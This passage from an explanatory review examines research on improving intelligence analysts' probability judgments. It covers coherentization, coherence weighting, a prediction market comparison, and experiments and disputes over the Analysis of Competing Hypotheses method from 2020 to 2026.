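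This guarantee covers squared error but not MAE, the measure that Mandel and colleagues used. The example analyst's MAE is 0.085 both before and after, because two answers were too high and improved by 0.05 each, while the other two were already too low and got worse by the same amount. For an analyst who answered 0.58, 0.10, 0.41 and 0.26, MAE would rise from 0.16 to 0.21, because correcting one large overestimate would also lower three answers that were already slightly low. Coherentization is most useful when people err in the same direction on most of their answers, as they do when the unpacking effect inflates all four.

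### Results on the tribe task

Coherentization worked well on the British analysts' inflated totals, lowering MAE from 0.23 to 0.15, a cut of 35 percent. It helped the ACH group most because that group's totals were further from 1. Dividing each probability by the analyst's total did slightly better, at 0.13, but a single case is a poor basis for choosing between the two methods. When Mandel and colleagues coherentized the answers and averaged them across all fifty analysts, MAE fell to 0.09, 61 percent below the original figure.

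Mandel and colleagues drew groups of different sizes at random from the sample and found that most of the gain from averaging came with the first three members, so an agency would not need fifty people. Adding a second analyst made a lower error significantly more likely, as did adding a third, but no later addition did. Coherence weighting was slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

The 61 percent looks less impressive when compared with the effect of the same treatment on random numbers, a comparison that Mandel and colleagues made themselves. The table gives the MAE at each stage. The last figure for random answers is a calculation, based on the fact that coherentized random answers favour no tribe, so the average of many sets approaches 25 percent for each tribe.

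| | Analysts | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Coherentized | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Coherentized, then averaged over a large group | 0.09 | about 0.135 |

Random answers contain no knowledge, but they improve by about the same proportion as the analysts' answers. Much of the gain therefore came from removing impossible totals and cancelling out scatter, so Mandel and colleagues warned against crediting the fall in MAE to the wisdom of crowds.

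Some of the gain from averaging did reflect knowledge, however. As groups grew larger, their averages ranked the four tribes more accurately, whereas averages of random answers did not. Individual analysts knew a little about which tribes were more likely, and averaging reduced the errors that obscured this knowledge.

Even after coherentization, the typical analyst was less accurate than answering 25 percent for every tribe would have been (a calculated MAE of 0.135). The average of all fifty analysts' corrected judgments was about as accurate as copying the base rates (0.095, also calculated). Post-analytic methods greatly improved poor judgments but did not make them good on this task. Real questions seldom come with a table of base rates to copy, so this comparison is harsher than an agency would usually face.

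### When coherent people know more

The failure of coherence weighting surprised Mandel and colleagues because Karvetski, Olson and colleagues had found in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) that it was up to 30 percent better than a plain average. Their 58 students judged sets of related statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Some students saw the related statements together, and others saw them far apart.

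*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed these answers to find out why the method works. It also used four experiments in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle on an imaginary island. The researchers tried three weighting formulas at three strengths in groups of up to 100, drawn repeatedly from the participants. At best, coherence weighting reduced MAE by 21.4 percent on the general-knowledge questions and 38.0 percent on the turtle problems, compared with equal weights. The researchers tested a very large number of combinations, so an agency choosing its settings in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

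On the general-knowledge questions, coherence was a clue to who knew the facts. Someone who knows that Armstrong came first will give 1, 0, 0 and 1 without thinking about the rules of probability. Someone who is guessing will struggle to stay consistent, particularly when dozens of other questions separate the related ones. Weighting answers by coherence worked better when related statements were far apart, which made it harder to be coherent by memory or calculation. An agency that wanted to weight answers this way would scatter related questions, although this makes the analysts' raw answers less coherent.

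The turtle problems gave people all the statistics they needed to calculate the answers with Bayes's theorem. The same skill made answers both coherent and correct, so Collins and colleagues recommend making such questions as clear as possible. The tribe task also supplied the statistics, but its coherence check tested only whether four numbers summed to 1, so an analyst could pass with wrong answers for the individual tribes. Mandel and colleagues offered a compatible explanation in 2018, that nobody had private knowledge of the tribes for the weights to reflect, and that coherentization had perhaps already produced most of the possible improvement.

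Coherence weighting can also do harm when people are coherent for a bad reason. A student who has no idea whether Armstrong was first on the moon may give 0.5 to the statement and 0.5 to its opposite, which sum to 1 as they should. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues dealt with this "fifty-fifty blip" by also using related statements. Someone who gives 0.5 to Armstrong, 0.5 to Aldrin and 0.5 to "Armstrong or Aldrin" is incoherent, because the last figure should be the sum of the first two.

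The turtle experiments had less protection against people who were coherent but inaccurate. Four people answered 0.5 to everything and counted as coherent, although their MAE was about 0.25. With the harshest weights, a group of 100 did slightly worse than a group of 25 in one version of the task, because the larger group was more likely to include one of these people, whom the formula then weighted heavily. Confident people who are wrong pose a similar problem, since someone who is certain that Aldrin was the first person on the Moon can be perfectly coherent. Collins and colleagues suggest screening out people who give the same answer throughout, and they favour moderate weights for large groups. They found little benefit from adding members beyond about ten.

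They also tested whether people who were coherent on some questions deserved more weight on others. This weighting worked fairly well for the turtle problems, which all required the same skill, but helped little on general knowledge. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), Fan, Budescu, Mandel and Himmelstein likewise found that the benefit was weaker on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights. Coherentization improved accuracy every time in that experiment. It therefore looks like the safer choice for an agency, which could also try coherence weighting where it can check the results.

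### The American prediction market

All of this evidence on coherence and averaging comes from artificial tasks, but Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared forecasts on real intelligence questions in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on a classified prediction market, where American analysts trade on whether events will happen and the prices serve as the group's probabilities. The reports gave likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to what happened than those estimates.

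Mandel and colleagues cited this result in 2018 as support for averaging. A year later Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate ...*, reanalysed the data and withdrew much of that support. The five readers had given their own forecasts on each question before they read the report. Mandel doubted that they could then set those forecasts aside, and he compared the Brier scores of everything they had produced with the market's:

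| Source of the forecast | Mean Brier score | p, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 | – |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading the report | 0.194 | 0.74 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 | 0.001 |
| The same estimates, updated for later news | 0.238 | 0.01 |
| Readers' own forecasts, updated | 0.150 | 0.09 |

Working alone, the readers were about as accurate as the market, and perhaps more accurate after updating. This makes it hard to attribute the market's lead over the reports to the wisdom of crowds. The market's traders also had the advantages of choosing which questions to answer, deciding when to revise their answers and receiving clear feedback, while analysts writing reports usually work on assigned topics to a deadline.

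Mandel also claimed that the readers' own views had contaminated their estimates of what the reports meant, but the evidence for this is weaker. The readers' own forecasts and their estimates from the reports had a correlation of 0.52, but some correlation would appear even if every reader interpreted the text faithfully, because informed people who study the same question often agree. He also found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of readers' own forecasts and the accuracy of their estimates from the reports, but that figure comes from only five people. The reports may have been less accurate than the market, or the readers may have introduced errors when they turned the prose into numbers.

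Mandel concluded that the study neither confirmed nor ruled out a benefit from the market. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, some of whom would state numerical probabilities from the start so that nobody had to guess what their reports meant. He thought such a trial would be simple to design and that the main obstacle was that agencies rarely allow them.

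## Further tests of ACH and the dispute over them, 2020 to 2026

Mandel's next two experiments on ACH, both published in 2020, had participants play the part of analysts. One tested an obvious fix for ACH's arithmetic, replacing it with Bayes's theorem. The other tested whether ACH does better when the evidence is vague, as it usually is in intelligence work.

### ACH against a Bayesian method

In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared ACH with "factorized Bayes's theorem", which splits the theorem into parts for a person to work through. Participants judged the probabilities of three hypotheses about a single case. Neither method made their answers more accurate, and ACH made them less coherent.

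The Bayesian method was built on the correct formula but did not help either, which complicates Mandel's criticism of ACH's arithmetic. People using the formula still have to supply the numbers, and mistakes in those numbers carry through to the answer.

Neither method helped people deal with correlated evidence. An analyst who thinks an attack is as likely as not should raise the probability to 67 percent after reading a report that is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming. A second report that merely copies the first should not change that estimate, but an analyst who counts both will reach 80 percent. ACH has no step for removing duplicate evidence, and its users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. They did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that people copied their ratings from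 one row to the next when the rows looked alike.

Some participants gave probabilities both before and after they used ACH. When the researchers averaged these judgments across people, the averages from before ACH were more accurate, and this advantage grew with group size. This is probably because ACH led people to make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel. Coherentization and averaging greatly improved accuracy, as they had with the British analysts.

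### Gang member or street artist?

For their test with vaguer evidence, Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadian citizens with university degrees through an online survey panel. The participants imagined that they worked for a law enforcement agency and decided whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist.

Every case had three items of evidence. A background check described one of the two possibilities as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants each named one of the possibilities. Each informant had a rating on a NATO scale, which uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. An A1 informant is completely reliable and has completely credible information. An F3 informant is one whose reliability cannot be judged and whose information is possibly true. Before seeing any cases, participants said what probability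 each of these labels meant to them.

The researchers used these personal translations to calculate what each participant should have concluded. Take someone for whom "likely" means 75 percent, F3 means 55 percent and A1 means 95 percent. In one case the background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist, an F3 informant agrees, and an A1 informant says he is a gang member. Treating an informant's percentage as the chance of a true report, Bayes's theorem gives

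P(gang member | evidence) = (0.25 × 0.45 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.55 × 0.05) = 0.107 / 0.1275 = 0.84

Two of the three items favour "street artist", but the reliable informant outweighs both. If this participant answered 0.70 for gang member and 0.40 for street artist, the answers would favour the correct hypothesis, but they would add up to 1.10 and be too cautious.

The control group worked without a technique. The ACH group used an online form that imitated the software analysts use. They rated each item's credibility, relevance and consistency with both hypotheses, and the form turned the ratings into scores. Participants then added up the inconsistent scores, as Heuer prescribed, before giving their probabilities. The form dealt with one objection to the experiment with British analysts, most of whom had ignored the inconsistency rule. But these participants had only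 a short introduction to ACH, and they could still give any probabilities they liked.

ACH did not improve coherence on any measure. Both groups gave the two possibilities a total probability above 1, and the excess grew from 0.13 to 0.21 as the evidence in a case became stronger overall. ACH neither reduced nor increased this error, and it did not bring people's answers closer to the ones that followed from their own translations.

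The six cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair had the same evidence, but with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent person would swap the two probabilities. The average discrepancy was 0.22 in the ACH group and 0.18 in the control group (p = 0.051). Karvetski and Mandel describe the ACH users as less reliable, which is slightly stronger than the evidence allows. The result weakly supports the suspicion of Chang and colleagues that filling in a matrix adds noise, and it does not support the usual assumption that a fixed procedure makes people more consistent.

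People in both groups were also far too cautious. Based on the probabilities they themselves gave the labels, their answers should have been 0.33 away from 0.5 on average. Their actual answers were 0.13 away, after the researchers rescaled each pair to add up to 1. Some of this gap may come from the calculation. Nearly a third of participants had given at least one label a probability of 0 or 1, which the researchers changed to 0.0001 or 0.9999 so that the theorem would work. One such label can make the calculated answer almost certain, and these participants may not have meant to be that certain.

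Participants using ACH also gave weight to evidence that should have made no difference. If a participant thinks an F3 informant is right half the time, the informant's claim is no more informative than a coin toss. Such claims still moved the ACH ratings towards what the informant had said, by about 30 percent as much as evidence the participant considered certain, so three of these informants could almost cancel out a perfect one. ACH may not have caused this, because the control group did not rate the evidence and might have made the same mistake.

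The experiment could not measure accuracy because words like "likely" have no exact value from which to calculate a correct answer. Karvetski and Mandel argue that coherent people tend to be more accurate, so the results are indirect evidence about accuracy at best. Some participants also seem to have answered carelessly, since in about a quarter of cases they recommended the classification they had just rated less probable. Carelessness would make any effect of ACH harder to detect, although a sample more than four times the size of the British one partly makes up for that.

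### Tests of bias by other researchers

Researchers outside Mandel's group have mostly asked whether ACH reduces bias, which was Heuer's main purpose for it. Martha Whitesmith tested it in 2019 with an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the tendency to weigh evidence differently depending on the order in which it arrives. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, add that confirmation bias influenced the scoring of the matrix in Whitesmith's work. A matrix cannot protect analysts from bias if their favourite hypothesis already affects their ratings.

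In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some students learned about ACH and the others received general information about bias. They could then choose questions from a list of 24 to learn more about the case. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and rated exonerating evidence as more important. The students showed no confirmation bias, so the study provides little evidence on whether ACH reduces it. Maegherman and colleagues also concluded that the students had not applied the method properly, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

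The British analysts had shown little confirmation bias without ACH, and a later study found much the same among Dutch ones. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets a set of matrices with the ratings already filled in. The researchers arranged the ratings so that the participants' choices showed which evidence they were counting. Two further matrices had different credibility labels, to test whether participants changed their conclusion when its sources became less credible.

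| Evidence the analyst counted | Share of analysts | Share of these who responded to credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both for and against each hypothesis | 66% | 98% |
| Only evidence for | 19% | 73% |
| Only evidence against, as ACH teaches | 15% | 33% |

Most of the analysts used a better strategy than the one ACH would have taught them. The last row represents only nine people, so it is weak evidence that counting only inconsistent evidence makes analysts neglect credibility. The matrices also showed everyone the evidence on both sides, and analysts who have to find their own evidence might be more one-sided.

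Dhami and colleagues also tested the layout of the matrix on 161 staff and students at a British university. Participants were least likely to rely on supporting evidence alone when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence was in columns, the reverse of Heuer's arrangement. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read across a row and deal with one hypothesis at a time, which Heuer had wanted to avoid. Nobody in the study carried out the full ACH procedure, so the result concerns only the layout, but an agency could adopt that layout at almost no cost.

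The newest test concerns German courts, where psychologists sometimes assess whether a witness's account is credible. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, to test whether people would side with whoever had hired them. The ACH group then filled in a matrix with three hypotheses: that the account was true, that it was a deliberate lie, or that someone had influenced the witness. The control group followed the standard German approach, which already requires experts to consider alternative explanations and try to reject them.

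On a scale from 0 to 100, the ACH group rated the account's credibility at about 26 on average and the control group at about 24. The hiring party had no significant effect on these ratings, but it did affect which evidence people called most important. Those hired by the defence chose more evidence against the witness than those hired by the victim's lawyer, and ACH did not reduce the difference. The average gap was wider with ACH (0.23 against 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1), but that could easily be due to chance.

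Because the standard German approach resembles ACH, the experiment mostly tested whether adding the matrix improves that approach. The researchers had planned for 206 participants but settled for fewer because too many volunteers lacked the necessary knowledge, so they could have missed a small benefit. Like the graffiti cases, the case in this experiment had no correct answer. Otzipka and Volbert think it would be premature to reject ACH, and they want tests with larger samples and people trained in the method.

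The best result for ACH so far is that it improved British analysts' recognition of useful evidence. The same two researchers found no such improvement in an earlier German experiment, from 2025, so the benefit may depend on the task or the training.

### How much of the evidence is Mandel's

In 2024 Mandel and the cognitive scientist John Wilcox reviewed the tests of ACH. They found six experiments, described in seven articles, and concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and might do harm, though parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to make analysts learn or use it.

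Mandel was an author of four of the seven articles, which covered three of the six experiments. Lehner, Whitesmith and Maegherman and their colleagues ran the other three. Mandel had therefore produced half of the evidence he was judging, and he had criticised ACH in print before most of it existed. This does not make the results wrong. His experiments assigned people to groups at random, and some of their results favoured ACH. Two of the three kinds of benefit that Otzipka and Volbert list in their summary of earlier research come from the experiment with British analysts.

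The independent studies give little reason to think that ACH reduces bias in experienced analysts, which supports part of the conclusion. The two German experiments, which the review did not include, suggest the same. The evidence on accuracy is much less independent. Otzipka and Volbert cite only two experiments for the finding that ACH does not make people more accurate, and both are Mandel's. An experiment by another group, on a problem with a known answer, would do more to settle whether ACH improves accuracy than another review would.

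### What remains of the case for ACH

Heuer called ACH a "proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, and recommended it for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave an "audit trail". The experiments do not refute the second claim, and Otzipka and Volbert give a small example of how such a trail can help. To decide which side a participant thought a piece of evidence favoured, they could check the matrices in the ACH group but had to rely on the participant's wording in the control group. A supervisor could use a matrix in the same way if the analyst had actually based the conclusion on it, which the British analysts often had not.

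Heuer also recommended ACH for teams. Analysts with different specialities can fill in one matrix together, and it shows them where they disagree. The experiments described above tested people working alone, so they do not show whether ACH helps teams. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research body, has funded work on structured methods for groups. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes one of four academic teams that IARPA funded. The team built software for groups to map causes and probabilities together. That method uses Bayesian networks, so even a good result would not show that teams benefit from Heuer's matrix.

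ACH might also help analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. The experiments could not show this either, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses. Mandel and Irwin cite Coulthart's review of SATs, which found that group brainstorming, a related technique that the CIA's handbook recommends, leads to fewer and worse ideas. ACH could still do better, since filling in a matrix is different from brainstorming.

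The strongest remaining argument for ACH may be that the test problems were too small. A written list is most useful when there is more evidence than an analyst can remember, but the graffiti cases had three items each and the tribe task had twelve. Real cases can involve far more reports, some of them false, and an analyst may work on them for months. Karvetski and Mandel also suggest that ACH could help the weakest analysts while distracting the best ones from the substance of the problem, a difference that would not show up in an average. Nobody has shown that ACH helps with larger cases or weaker analysts, but an agency could test both.

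Supporters of ACH do not appear to have published a detailed reply to these experiments. Houck, in *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, recommends the method to forensic scientists because it makes reasoning explicit and open to challenge, and calls it one of the most underused tools in criminal investigation. Houck bases this recommendation on the method's design and on years of teaching it, without addressing whether people who use ACH reach better conclusions.

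### Mandel's alternative and the agencies' rules

In 2023 Mandel and Irwin argued that agencies should stop concentrating on bias and look for anything that improves analysis. They first proposed applying post-analytic methods, such as extremizing, coherentization and weighted averaging, to real intelligence. Extremizing had already worked on past Canadian forecasts, but most of the evidence for the other two came from artificial tasks. For further tests, they suggested using data from the American prediction market and from Cosmic Bazaar, a British government forecasting platform. They noted that American agencies were already planning to use artificial intelligence in analysis, and argued that statistical corrections would disrupt the work less than artificial intelligence would.

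Mandel and Irwin's second proposal was much more speculative. They suggested that agencies study whether analysts would think better with more sleep, regular exercise, a healthier diet and perhaps supplements, including caffeine with a compound from green tea. They also suggested that agencies could offer devices that track sleep and health. Some of these ideas have research behind them, but Mandel and Irwin acknowledged that nobody had tried them on intelligence analysis. Evidence that they help memory or attention in other settings does not show that they would improve analysts' probability estimates.

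The proposal also carries risks that a matrix does not. Health data could help a hostile service identify or pressure an analyst, and employees might reasonably object to an employer taking an interest in their diet and sleep. Mandel and Irwin raised such concerns and called for trials first. They accuse agencies of adopting SATs without testing them because they sounded sensible, and an agency that adopted a sleep programme in the same way would repeat that mistake.

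The experiments do not seem to have changed any agency's rules. According to Mandel and Irwin, the American directive of 2007 required analysts to use appropriate SATs "routinely". The 2015 version is worded more broadly, so an agency could drop ACH without breaking it. In Britain, a 2019 framework for training intelligence assessors still promoted SATs.
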